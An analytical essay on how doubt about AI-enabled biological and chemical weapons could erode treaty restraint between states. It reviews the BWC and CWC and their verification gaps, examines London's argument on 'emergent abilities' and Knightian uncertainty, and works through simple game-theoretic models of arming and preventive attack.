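# How doubt about AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons could unsettle restraint between states

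## The treaties against biological and chemical weapons, and the doubts AI raises

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to injure or kill. Almost every state has renounced both by treaty, and each keeps its promise partly because it believes that its rivals keep theirs. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that belief. AI models help scientists find and interpret technical knowledge. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data, can predict or design molecules, proteins and genomes. Both kinds of tool are dual-use, meaning that they have peaceful and military applications. A government that sees a rival adopt them for medicine cannot easily tell whether the rival has also gained a new means of making weapons.

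### What the two treaties ban

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has 190 parties, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Article I forbids parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, along with weapons and equipment for delivering them. Article II requires parties to destroy whatever they already had or turn it to peaceful use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of biological weapons in war.

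Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may lawfully hold the bacterium that causes anthrax to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it holds more than that work could justify. Whether a stock is legal therefore depends on its purpose, which outsiders can seldom observe.

The BWC also has no inspectorate, since negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. Its parties have instead exchanged information every year since 1987 through forms called confidence-building measures. The commitment to file them is political and has no legal force. In its annual report on arms-control compliance, the U.S. State Department (2025) counted just over 110 submissions in 2024, so roughly two parties in five filed nothing.

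The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) dates from 1993 and came into force in 1997. It had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. It bans the use of chemical weapons as well as their development, production and stockpiling. As with the biological treaty, whether a substance is banned depends on its purpose, because industry needs many toxic chemicals. The main difference between the two treaties is verification, meaning checks, by inspection or otherwise, on whether a state keeps a treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, sends inspectors to military and industrial sites. Article VI, quoted in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), also requires each party to declare its relevant chemicals and facilities every year. In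 2023 the OPCW finished verifying the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

China's record illustrates the difference between the two treaties. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and that the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections in the country by 2024. The State Department believes that China also ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated that programme, and no inspector has a mandate to check.

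Inspection also has limits. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and by 2016 its declared programme was thought to be gone. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites. SpaceWar reported that an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared munitions there in 2026, including aerial bombs and rockets. The OPCW had not found them in more than ten years of work on Syria, despite its legal powers.

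### What keeps states from arming

In a nonproliferation equilibrium, each state prefers not to acquire a weapon as long as it expects the others not to. Four things help maintain this equilibrium for biological and chemical weapons.

One reason for restraint is the weapons' low military value. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, two American specialists, observe in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only large-scale use of biological weapons on record. They take this as a sign that even the states that explored such weapons found little use for them. Chemical weapons have a similar but less secure reputation among soldiers. Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, points out that they have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite the ban and their supposed uselessness.

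The norm against these weapons and the fear of exposure that comes with it also matter. Governments keep biological weapons programmes more secret than almost anything else they do. Only the United States and Egypt have ever publicly acknowledged a biological weapons capability while their programmes were running.

The last support is the belief that others comply, and it is the one a new technology could most easily unsettle. Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues put suspicion of other countries' capabilities and intentions first among the possible motives for a state bioweapons programme. Their essay appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation.

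A small calculation shows how these supports fit together. Let *c* be what a state loses by arming when its rival has not armed: money, the risk of exposure, damage to its standing. Let *g* be what it gains, after the same costs, by having armed when the rival turns out to have armed too. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival's having armed, restraint is the better choice as long as

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *g*, or equivalently *p* < *c* / (*c* + *g*).

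With *c* at 4 and *g* at 1, in arbitrary units, the state arms only if it thinks the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to have armed. If *g* rises to 12, the threshold drops to 25 per cent. If a biological arsenal doesn't help even against a rival that has one, *g* is zero or negative, and suspicion alone never makes arming worthwhile. Cross and Carus are close to this position. Those who worry more about AI think it could raise *g*, or that governments will fear that it has done so.

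### Three kinds of doubt

Doubt about capability means not knowing what a technology makes possible, whoever uses it. In 2024, the annual threat assessment by American intelligence agencies raised the AI-assisted development of new chemical weapons as a hypothetical (Defense One, 2026). Specialists are also unsure. For *Revolution or Evolution*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year gathering expert opinion through interviews, a survey and a workshop, with funding from the US Defense Department. They concluded that AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction was an evolution, not yet a revolution. They relied on expert judgement because they found few historical cases or datasets and considered much of the existing literature speculative. Their conclusion records informed opinion in 2025, but it cannot give a government much assurance about models that did not exist when the experts answered.

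Doubt about adoption means not knowing whether a particular rival has used the technology to build a weapon. For example, Cross and Carus note that numerous reports say Taiwan had, or may have had, a biological programme in the 1970s and 1980s. They add that no details have emerged, although much is known about Taiwan's nuclear programme, which was equally secret.

Doubt about intent is uncertainty about what a rival wants a capability for. Iran's military-linked institutes, for example, do research that could serve public health, defence against disease or a weapon. The State Department judges that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn such research into lethal agents if its leaders order it, but says it does not know whether they have given any directive to maintain that flexibility.

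AI mainly adds to doubt about capability. When a company releases a more powerful model, it becomes harder to judge what any state might manage to do, and tests of AI models have so far only partly reduced that uncertainty. The release itself does not show what a particular military laboratory is doing or change what a particular leader wants.

Intelligence services detect weapons programmes largely through physical signs such as special munitions, dedicated units, training and exercises. Research leaves few such signs, and Cross and Carus regard it as almost indistinguishable from civilian science. If AI allowed a small team with computers to do work that once needed a large institute, outsiders would have even less to observe. A government that cannot rule this out has more reason to wonder whether its rival has already started a weapons programme, even if the rival's conduct has not changed.

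Doubt about intent grows in a different way. One reason to believe that a rival does not want biological weapons is that they have been of so little use, but that inference weakens once nobody is sure how useful AI could make them. Cross and Carus reject the idea that scientific advances are about to set off an arms race, but they accept that capabilities, including potential ones, can shape intent. Bajema and Zarka caution that in a world of limited resources, greater capability does not automatically lead to a weapon, and intent remains decisive. But a rival government has to estimate that intent from outside, which is difficult.

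Doubt about what a state could do with AI can easily become doubt about what it is already doing. In April 2025, the State Department wrote that China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence" and machine-learning tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. This is a weak claim about capability, since much the same could be said of any country with competent biologists and internet access. The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that China's military was using AI in its research on toxins and biology with potential military applications, although the State Department's published finding contained no evidence of such use.

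### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state that fears a rival's weapons may arm in response, which can alarm the rival. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma. The state may also attack, and that decision depends partly on when it expects the threat to arrive.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. Israel's bombing of the al-Kibar site in Syria in September 2007 was preventive. Syria had no nuclear weapon at the time, but international inspectors later judged that the building had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's air assault on Egypt in June 1967, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack.

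The case for prevention rests on a forecast, perhaps years ahead, of what the rival will be able to do and whether it will build the weapon, while a pre-emptive strike depends on judging what the rival intends to do in the next hours or days. International lawyers are much readier to accept pre-emption as self-defence. AI bears more directly on prevention because it mostly obscures what rivals may become able to do, though a government that already believed its enemy was armed could also misread a crisis.

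### Which states are under suspicion

The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, names four states in connection with the BWC. Its findings differ in strength, and most of the states' own accounts give little detail. In the right-hand column, China's denial comes from an earlier Arms Control Association fact sheet, and the other entries describe the states' own treaty submissions.

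| State | US finding | The state's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Reports "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated national offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare, and has filed nothing since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Has denied having a biodefence programme, while acknowledging some defensive studies |
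| China | Activities raise concerns under Article I; information on Article II is insufficient | Says that it complies and has never had an active programme |

The State Department contends that the weapons programme Russia inherited from the Soviet Union continued and evolved after 1991. It cites costly renovation at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad and Russia's continuing secrecy about the Soviet past. Both are consistent with a weapons programme, but a government might also renovate such a building to modernise its defences against disease. Any further evidence the United States holds is classified, so outside readers have to take the firmest part of the finding on trust.

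Russia has also made accusations against an American partner. A 2019 summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records Russia's complaint that the Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, was carrying out "double purpose" research on dangerous infectious diseases. The United States considered itself in compliance. Russia was raising the same kind of doubt about intent that the United States raises about Iran, and the BWC has no inspectorate to which either side could refer the question.

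Allegations about chemical weapons more often concern actual use. In 2022 the State Department found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold their CWC commitments (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). In May 2024 it accused Russia of using a choking agent and riot-control agents against Ukrainian troops (Shephard Media, *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine*). Britain has since complained of Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and pressed Sudan to publish its investigation into reported chemical weapons use there (UK government, *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

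At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, European governments reported the use of a rare frog toxin (Giordano, 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). Their finding concerned the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the United States accepted it as credible, according to Stricker (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an advocacy think tank in Washington. Russia accuses Ukraine of making chemical weapons. In FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, Stricker calls every earlier claim of that sort groundless. Chemists have known about the agents identified in these cases for decades, so the cases are evidence of strain on the norm against chemical weapons but provide little evidence about AI.

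The list of suspected biological weapons programmes is short by historical standards. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Seven states had one between the world wars, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the BWC had come into force. Today the total would be four even if Iran and China were counted along with Russia and North Korea. Most past programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. The Soviet programme was the great exception, employing tens of thousands of people and lasting more than six decades.

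More countries have been suspected of having programmes than have had them. Of the 44 countries that have come under suspicion since 1915, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, according to a study cited in Bertherat and colleagues' collection. Governments have also underestimated programmes. During the Second World War, Western authorities seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's biological weapons work, while the Allies overestimated Germany's.

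## The argument that doubt alone can push states to arm

Governments have often misjudged one another's biological weapons programmes, and AI gives them more to be unsure about. Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this uncertainty can itself undermine restraint in his 2024 essay *"Emergent Abilities," AI, and Biosecurity*, published in the same collection as the essay by Bertherat and colleagues. He thinks that if doubt about what AI makes possible is credible enough, it can leave states feeling "compelled to act", either to strengthen their position or to protect it. He does not claim that AI has produced a new weapon.

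### Four meanings of "emergent abilities"

London starts from the phrase "emergent abilities", which AI researchers had made popular. Some researchers reported that as language models grew, they gained abilities that smaller models lacked, such as planning or reasoning about causes. London finds both words ambiguous. "Emergent" can mean that people could not predict something, or that something new has come into existence. An "ability" can be a task people can use a system to perform, or a capacity inside the system that enables it to do so. Combining these meanings gives four different claims.

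| | Ability as a task | Ability as an internal capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent as hard to predict | Nobody knows how well a larger model will do on new tasks | Nobody knows whether a larger model will develop surprising capacities, perhaps enabling it to do what humans cannot |
| Emergent as newly existing | Text prediction proves useful for many more tasks than expected, though the model's inner workings are of the same kind | At some scale, a model acquires new capacities, such as reasoning or planning |

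The bottom row contains what London calls the evolutionary and revolutionary readings of AI. Developers train language models to predict the next token, a short string of letters. On the evolutionary reading, a model only predicts tokens, however useful the results. It recombines patterns from its training data without tracking the causes behind them, so it will keep making things up. A weapons programme could use such a model to find and organise existing knowledge. On the revolutionary reading, a model trained on enough text forms an internal representation of a field such as biochemistry. The model might then reason its way to toxins or pathogens beyond human reach today.

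London thinks the evidence for the revolutionary reading is weak. He cites experiments in which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave language models planning problems, then renamed the objects without changing the problems' structure. The models solved almost none of the renamed problems. Those experiments date from 2023, so they cannot settle the question for later models. But London's strategic argument requires only that some governments take the revolutionary reading seriously, even if it is false.

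In *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, the political scientist Yelena Biberman writes that genetically engineered weapons favour the attacker and are extremely difficult to detect in advance. She believes that gene editing, AI and related advances are overcoming many of the problems that once made biological weapons impractical. She cites scientific advances and official statements of concern but identifies no finished weapon. Her essay would give a defence ministry reason to worry, but not enough information to judge how serious the threat is.

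London's distinction has a weakness. A rival government cares less about what happens inside a model than about what people can do with it, and one does not always indicate the other. A purely statistical tool might find a harmful molecule that no chemist had thought of, while a model that truly understood biochemistry might add nothing to what a good laboratory could already do. A government could therefore accept the evolutionary reading and still fear an unexpected weapon.

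### From calculable risk to Knightian uncertainty

London argues that if AI progress is evolutionary, governments face a familiar problem, which decision theorists call decision-making under risk. They can list the possible outcomes and their own options, and attach at least a rough probability to each outcome. A better model may make a rival's success more likely, but the list stays much the same.

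On the revolutionary reading, states face Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. A decision-maker under this kind of uncertainty cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. London gives the example of an AI system that devises a biological weapon of a type nobody has imagined, with a new means of delivery and an effect nobody has considered. He asks whether a government should prepare for such an event, and points out that it is hard to give a coherent probability to something one cannot describe.

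Under ordinary risk, a government can multiply each harm and benefit by its probability and compare the totals. London expects some governments facing Knightian uncertainty to take a precautionary approach instead, giving priority to averting extremely bad outcomes, however unlikely. A small chance of disaster would then weigh as heavily as a large one. If a government believes that its own weapon would avert the disaster, it has a reason to build one, even if nobody has shown that a rival's weapon exists or could exist.

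His support for this claim is weak. He cites a 1991 article on the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which regulators act against a possible harm before they have proof. This analogy does not show that caution favours arming, because a cautious regulator usually stops someone else from doing something dangerous, while a government that arms as a precaution does something dangerous itself.

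London also describes how such fears could damage the treaties directly. Governments that believe language models can greatly accelerate weapons programmes may conclude that nonproliferation is no longer feasible. They may also come to regard a state that develops such models as violating the ban on biological or chemical weapons, even if it has no weapons laboratory.

This is a strained reading of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), because a general language model built to write software and answer questions is not an agent, a toxin or a means of delivery. The accusation would be stronger against a state whose military had trained a model specifically to design agents for use in war. Even a weak legal case could have political effects, since the BWC has no inspectorate to examine it. And a government that counted AI development as a violation would have to conclude that every leading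 AI power had already broken the treaty. London also fears that states trying to rescue nonproliferation would restrict AI research in ways that violate people's rights. He recommends clearer language and more rigorous testing of what AI models can do.

### Why fear can lead a peaceful state to arm

London's argument depends on an older theory about why states that want only to be left alone may still arm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis traced the security dilemma to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises.

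Jervis illustrated the problem with the stag hunt, a story he took from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects another will leave has reason to leave first. Jervis applied the same order of preference to states: mutual disarmament is best, being the only one armed comes next, then an arms race, and being disarmed among armed rivals is worst. States can end up in an arms race even though they all prefer mutual disarmament.

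According to Jervis, fear of that worst outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do, but one that might be destroyed has to respond to the first ambiguous sign. He cites the American debate over whether to rush developing the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. The two camps could have agreed on how likely a Soviet bomb was and still disagreed about what to do.

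Doubt about what AI makes possible can also push a state to arm, because it can raise what the government expects to lose by staying unarmed, even if its estimate of the rival's honesty stays the same. The effect would differ from state to state. A large country with good hospitals and a nuclear arsenal is less vulnerable if it misjudges the threat than a small neighbour with neither, so the same news about AI might frighten the small country much more.

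Jervis identified two conditions that determine how severe the dilemma is: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If defence has the advantage and the two kinds of arms look different, peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. If attack has the advantage and the arms look alike, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, a situation Jervis called "doubly dangerous". The danger is smaller in the mixed cases. States can still be fairly safe if the arms look alike but defence has the advantage, and they can at least recognise preparations for an attack if attack has the advantage but the arms look different.

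Offensive and defensive work in biology is hard to tell apart. In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz (2009) describes considerable overlap in the equipment, materials and knowledge needed for biological weapons, civilian medicine and biological defence. In *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, Malet (2010) observes that researchers who want to know how an enemy might make a pathogen resistant to drugs first have to make it resistant themselves. Defence researchers on each side therefore assumed that their counterparts would exploit the latest technology, and concluded that they needed to do more research themselves. Dual-use AI models make this problem worse.

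It is harder to say whether attack has the advantage. In a companion page for the website Rorotoko, Koblentz explains that the great variety of possible agents gives the attacker flexibility and complicates the defender's task, and that an attacker needs only a small amount because pathogens multiply inside their hosts. Biberman agrees that such weapons favour attack. Jervis, however, used a narrower definition, under which attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. A disease can be hard to stop without helping anyone to take territory. Jervis also saw that deterrence can substitute for defence. Nobody could stop a nuclear attack, but because the attacker would be destroyed in turn, Jervis treated the result as equivalent to an advantage for defence. A state that could identify a biological attacker and retaliate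 by other means would be in a similar position, which is why the difficulty of tracing an attack to its source is so important to Biberman's argument.

### A game of arming and restraint

A simple game shows how doubt about capability can push states to arm even when the evidence about a rival hasn't changed. Two states each decide whether to arm, and neither can see the other's choice. The numbers below show what one state receives from each outcome. They follow Jervis's order of preference but are otherwise arbitrary.

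| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is arming. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average. Arming is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Holding back is better when

4 − 4*p* > 3 − *p*, or equivalently *p* < 1/3.

A state that puts the chance at one in five should keep its promise.

Now suppose, as in the simplest form of London's argument, that the state comes to fear that AI would make a rival's weapon devastating against an unarmed country, so that holding back against an armed rival pays −4 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4 − 8*p* on average, and arming is still worth 3 − *p*. The limit falls from 1/3 to 1/7. The state that put the chance at one in five should now arm, although it has learned nothing new about its rival.

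The result depends on the assumption that the state's own arsenal protects it. If the rival's AI-designed weapon would do as much damage to an armed country as to an unarmed one, the state also gets −4 when both arm. Arming is then worth 3 − 7*p* and holding back 4 − 8*p*. Restraint is better at any probability below 1, and the two choices are equal if the rival is certain to arm, so suspicion alone gives the state no reason to arm.

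As in the treaty calculation, restraint is best while *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *g*). The loss from arming against an unarmed rival, *c*, is always 1. The gain from arming against an armed rival, *g*, is 2 in the original game, 6 if AI endangers only the unarmed, and 0 if an arsenal gives no protection. If AI made things worse by the same amount for armed and unarmed states, *g* would still be 2 and the limit on *p* would still be 1/3. The argument that doubt pushes states to arm therefore works only if states fear that AI makes weapons more valuable to have as well as more dangerous. Many specialists doubt that biological weapons protect their owners at all.

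London's argument depends on Knightian uncertainty because, under ordinary calculation, a modest doubt about AI changes the game only slightly. Suppose the government thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI has lowered the unarmed state's payoff from 0 to −4. The expected payoff for holding back against an armed rival is then −0.4, and the limit on *p* falls only from 33 per cent to about 29 per cent. For the limit to fall to 1/7 (about 14 per cent), the government has to treat the feared outcome as certain, or adopt a rule under which its probability does not matter.

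### How a small suspicion can spread

In that game, the value of *p* was assumed. But a state's estimate of its rival should depend on what the rival believes about the state, which should depend in turn on what the state believes about the rival, and so on. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) analysed what happens when both sides reason this way.

In their model, each of two states knows how costly arming would be for itself but not for its rival. The cost can include money, politics and conscience. Call it *k*. A state that arms alone gains a small amount *m*, a state that holds back while its rival arms loses a large amount *d*, and mutual restraint pays zero. A few possible governments have costs below *m* and would arm whatever the rival did. All the others would prefer mutual restraint. A government arms if its cost is below

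(1 − *p*) × *m* + *p* × *d*.

Even a small chance of facing an aggressive government makes arming worthwhile for governments for which it costs slightly more. All governments can work this out, so they raise their estimates of *p*, which leads governments with still higher costs to arm too.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 10, *m* is 0.5, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. About 6 per cent of possible governments would arm regardless. Once the others allow for that, 14 per cent would arm. Further rounds of reasoning raise the share to 22, 33, 45, 60, 78, 98 and finally 100 per cent, so both states arm with certainty even though each knew that the other was very probably peaceful.

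Baliga and Sjöström showed that this always happens if, for every cost *k*, the share of possible governments with costs below *k*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *k*. An even spread of costs meets this condition. If governments with low costs are rare, the condition fails and the spiral can stop early. For example, if the share with costs below *k* is (*k*/8)² instead of *k*/8, with the other numbers unchanged, fewer than one government in 200 ends up arming.

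Fear of AI raises *d*, the loss a state suffers if it is caught unarmed. If low-cost governments remain that rare but *d* rises from 10 to 40, the spiral no longer stops and everyone arms, even though no government has become more aggressive and the cost of arming has not fallen for anyone. Doubt about intent starts the process, because each state suspects that the other might be one of the few that would arm regardless. Doubt about capability then makes the suspicion spread, because it raises the loss a state expects if the suspicion is right and it has not armed. This version of London's argument is stronger than his own, because every government in it calculates with ordinary probabilities.

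The model assumes that a state that arms never suffers the loss *d*. If an armed state could suffer that loss as well, only governments drawn by the small gain *m* would arm, and their arming would give other governments no reason to follow. The distrust also has to be mutual, because the spiral cannot start if everyone knows one side's costs. The model further requires governments to reason through many rounds of what others expect, which real governments may not do. The short list of suspected biological weapons programmes suggests that the conditions for the spiral have not generally held for these weapons, perhaps because the norm against them makes arming costly for most governments.

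Expecting a rival to be aggressive can also make a state less willing to arm. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) used a bargaining game to show that aggressive moves are strategic complements, meaning that one side's move makes the other keener to respond in kind, when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the moves are strategic substitutes, and each side becomes less willing to be aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. Jervis had similarly argued that if an arms race becomes the worst outcome for both sides, a state that expects its rival to arm does better to hold back, though each is then tempted to convince the other that it will never back down. If AI made a biological war ruinous for everyone, fear could therefore discourage arming.

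### Does avoiding the worst outcome favour arming?

London expects that under Knightian uncertainty some governments will try above all to avoid disaster. The simplest rule of this kind, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If an arsenal protects its owner and being caught unarmed is worth −4, the worst result of holding back is −4 and the worst result of arming is 2. A government that follows the rule arms, even if it thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that its rival is armed.

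But the rule also favors arming in the original game, where AI plays no part. There, the worst result of holding back is 0 and the worst result of arming is still 2. Governments that followed this rule would have armed long before anyone worried about AI. Almost all have renounced these weapons, so either most do not follow the rule or they do not believe an arsenal would protect them. London could reply that governments change their rule when uncertainty becomes deep enough. That is possible, but his argument then rests on a prediction about psychology, and he offers no example of a government that changed its rule this way.

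Officials do sometimes reason like this. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, since it would be no worse off if both did and much worse off if only Russia did. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. A government focused on the worst case can overlook mutual restraint, even when that is the outcome it would most like to preserve.

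A government that cannot put a precise probability on a rival's arming might still give a range, such as 2 to 10 per cent, and prepare for the worst figure in it. If being caught unarmed is worth −4 and an arsenal protects its owner, holding back is worth at least 3.2 and arming at least 2.9, so the government keeps its promise. If the range extends to 30 per cent, these minimums fall to 1.6 and 2.7, and the government arms. Evidence about the rival can therefore change the decision under this rule, whereas under maximin no reassurance would change it unless it removed the possibility of a rival's weapon altogether.

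A government following maximin also stops choosing to arm once it considers what its own programme might cause. A pathogen could escape from the laboratory, or a rival could discover the programme and retaliate. If the worst of these disasters has a value of −10, arming has the worst possible outcome, so the government holds back however unlikely that disaster is. An expected-value calculation also takes the disaster's probability into account. Suppose that being caught unarmed has a value of −4, that an arsenal would protect the government, and that there is a one in five chance that the rival is arming. Arming then has an expected value of 2.8, compared with 2.4 for holding back. A 5 per cent chance of the −10 disaster lowers the value of arming to about 2.2, so holding back becomes the better choice.

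When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", as Biberman recalls. Another reason was that he doubted they were much use on the battlefield or as a deterrent. The philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal similarly argue that pathogens engineered to cause pandemics spread too easily and uncontrollably to be useful for attack or deterrence, according to Paxton and Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*.

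The view that AI is revolutionary makes this objection stronger. If AI could help a rival produce a weapon with unforeseeable effects, a government that used AI to build its own weapon could not foresee that weapon's effects either. It would add a second unknown danger, this time on its own territory.

Any worst-case rule also has a problem under Knightian uncertainty. It requires a government to compare the worst outcomes, but the government cannot list them all and can compare only the disasters that somebody has thought of. An intelligence service may think first of an undetected foreign weapon, and a health ministry of a leak from a national laboratory, so the government's decision could depend on whose list it uses. Jervis noticed a similar bias among leaders who do not understand the security dilemma. They believe that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by increasing their arms,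 and they overlook the danger that their rivals will do the same.

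## The argument that doubt can provoke a preventive attack

A state that suspects a rival of developing biological weapons has no reason to build its own if they would not protect it. It may still have a reason to attack, because destroying the rival's laboratory removes the danger. Leaders who see no use for these weapons may still fear what a reckless rival would do with them. The poor military record of biological weapons therefore does less to discourage preventive attack than to discourage arming.

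### When an attack seems worthwhile

Let *p* be the probability that a rival has a hidden weapons programme, *L* the loss the state expects if the programme succeeds, and *C* the cost of attacking, including casualties, retaliation and diplomatic damage. If an attack would certainly destroy the programme, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

If a state expects to lose 100 by leaving a rival's weapons programme alone and 20 by attacking, it attacks once it thinks the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to have a programme. If AI raises the feared loss from a programme to 400, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A government that had put the likelihood at 10 per cent all along would now attack.

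If governments attack as soon as their suspicion reaches 5 per cent, and their estimates are accurate on average, 95 per cent of their attacks will hit a state with no programme. The attackers lose 400 in total from twenty attacks and avert a loss of 400 through the one that hits a real programme. They break even, so by their own reckoning the attacks are not irrational. This calculation leaves out the harm to the other nineteen countries.

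AI could also make a programme harder to find. An attacker that doesn't know which of many laboratories to hit has to bomb a large number of them, or invade and search. If that raises the cost to 120 while the feared loss stays at 400, the threshold is 30 per cent, higher than it was before AI. Doubt about whether an attack would work also raises the threshold. At a cost of 20 and a feared loss of 400, an attack that is certain to destroy the programme is worthwhile above 5 per cent, but one with only a one-in-four chance is worthwhile above 20 per cent. Whether AI makes preventive attacks more likely therefore depends on whether it raises the feared loss by a larger factor than the cost of a successful strike.

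### Why hidden arming makes peace unstable

This calculation takes the suspicion *p* as given. In *Known Unknowns*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2014) derived it from the rival's incentives. Their simplest model has two periods and two states, a target and a deterrer. The target first decides in secret whether to develop weapons, at a cost *k*, that would be ready in the second period. If the target is arming, the deterrer finds out with probability *s*. There are no false alarms. The deterrer then either attacks, which stops the weapons from arriving, or offers the target a share of whatever the two states dispute. In the second period, a target with new weapons would do better in a war, so it can insist on a larger share.

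In this model, *L* is what the deterrer loses if the target acquires the weapons, which equals what the target gains. *C* is everything a preventive war would destroy. It includes both sides' losses because the deterrer could have kept that whole amount for itself in a peaceful settlement.

If *L* is no greater than *k*, arming doesn't repay its cost and the target never tries. If *L* is no greater than *C*, a war would cost more than it saved, so the deterrer never attacks and the target can arm in safety. Peace can hold even when *L* is larger than both, provided that arming is visible enough. The deterrer attacks any target it catches, so arming pays only if it escapes notice, and the target holds back as long as

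(1 − *s*) × *L* ≤ *k*.

A deterrer that sees everything has an *s* of 1, so the condition always holds. In this model, even an enormous shift in power does not cause a war if the deterrer would be certain to detect it in advance.

War becomes possible when *L* exceeds *C* and (1 − *s*) × *L* exceeds *k*. If the deterrer trusted the target completely, the target could arm with a good chance of getting away with it. If the deterrer were sure that the target was arming, it would attack, and a target that expected an attack would save its money. Neither certainty can last, so each side keeps the other guessing. The target arms with probability

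*q* = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *L*/*C*).

A deterrer that detects arming always attacks. One that has detected nothing leaves the target in peace with probability

*r* = *k* / ((1 − *s*) × *L*),

and otherwise attacks on suspicion alone. The table shows the results with *L* at 100, *C* at 20 and *k* at 10. A mistaken war is one against a target that was not arming.

| Chance of detecting arming | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
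|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 83% | 64% |
| 80% | 56% | 72% | 31% |
| 90% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

The rates of war are not forecasts, and they are so high because arming is cheap in this example, so only a strong likelihood of attack makes it unattractive. Better detection makes wars rarer and less often mistaken. Below 90 per cent, it also leads the target to arm more often, because a deterrer with better intelligence has more reason to feel safe when it sees nothing. When detection reaches 90 per cent, the target stops arming altogether. In each of the first three rows, the chance that an apparently innocent target is secretly arming is exactly 20 per cent, which is the attack threshold *C*/*L*.

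AI could move states out of the peaceful bottom row. If it made a secret programme cheaper, so that *k* fell from 10 to 2, the deterrer would have to detect arming 98 per cent of the time to keep the peace. If AI also raised the feared loss to 400, the required rate would be 99.5 per cent. No intelligence service could promise such a rate for biological research, which leaves few physical signs.

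The assumption that there are no false alarms does not fit biology well. A deterrer that took ambiguous signs, such as the renovation of Russia's military virology institute, as proof of a weapons programme would also attack innocent states.

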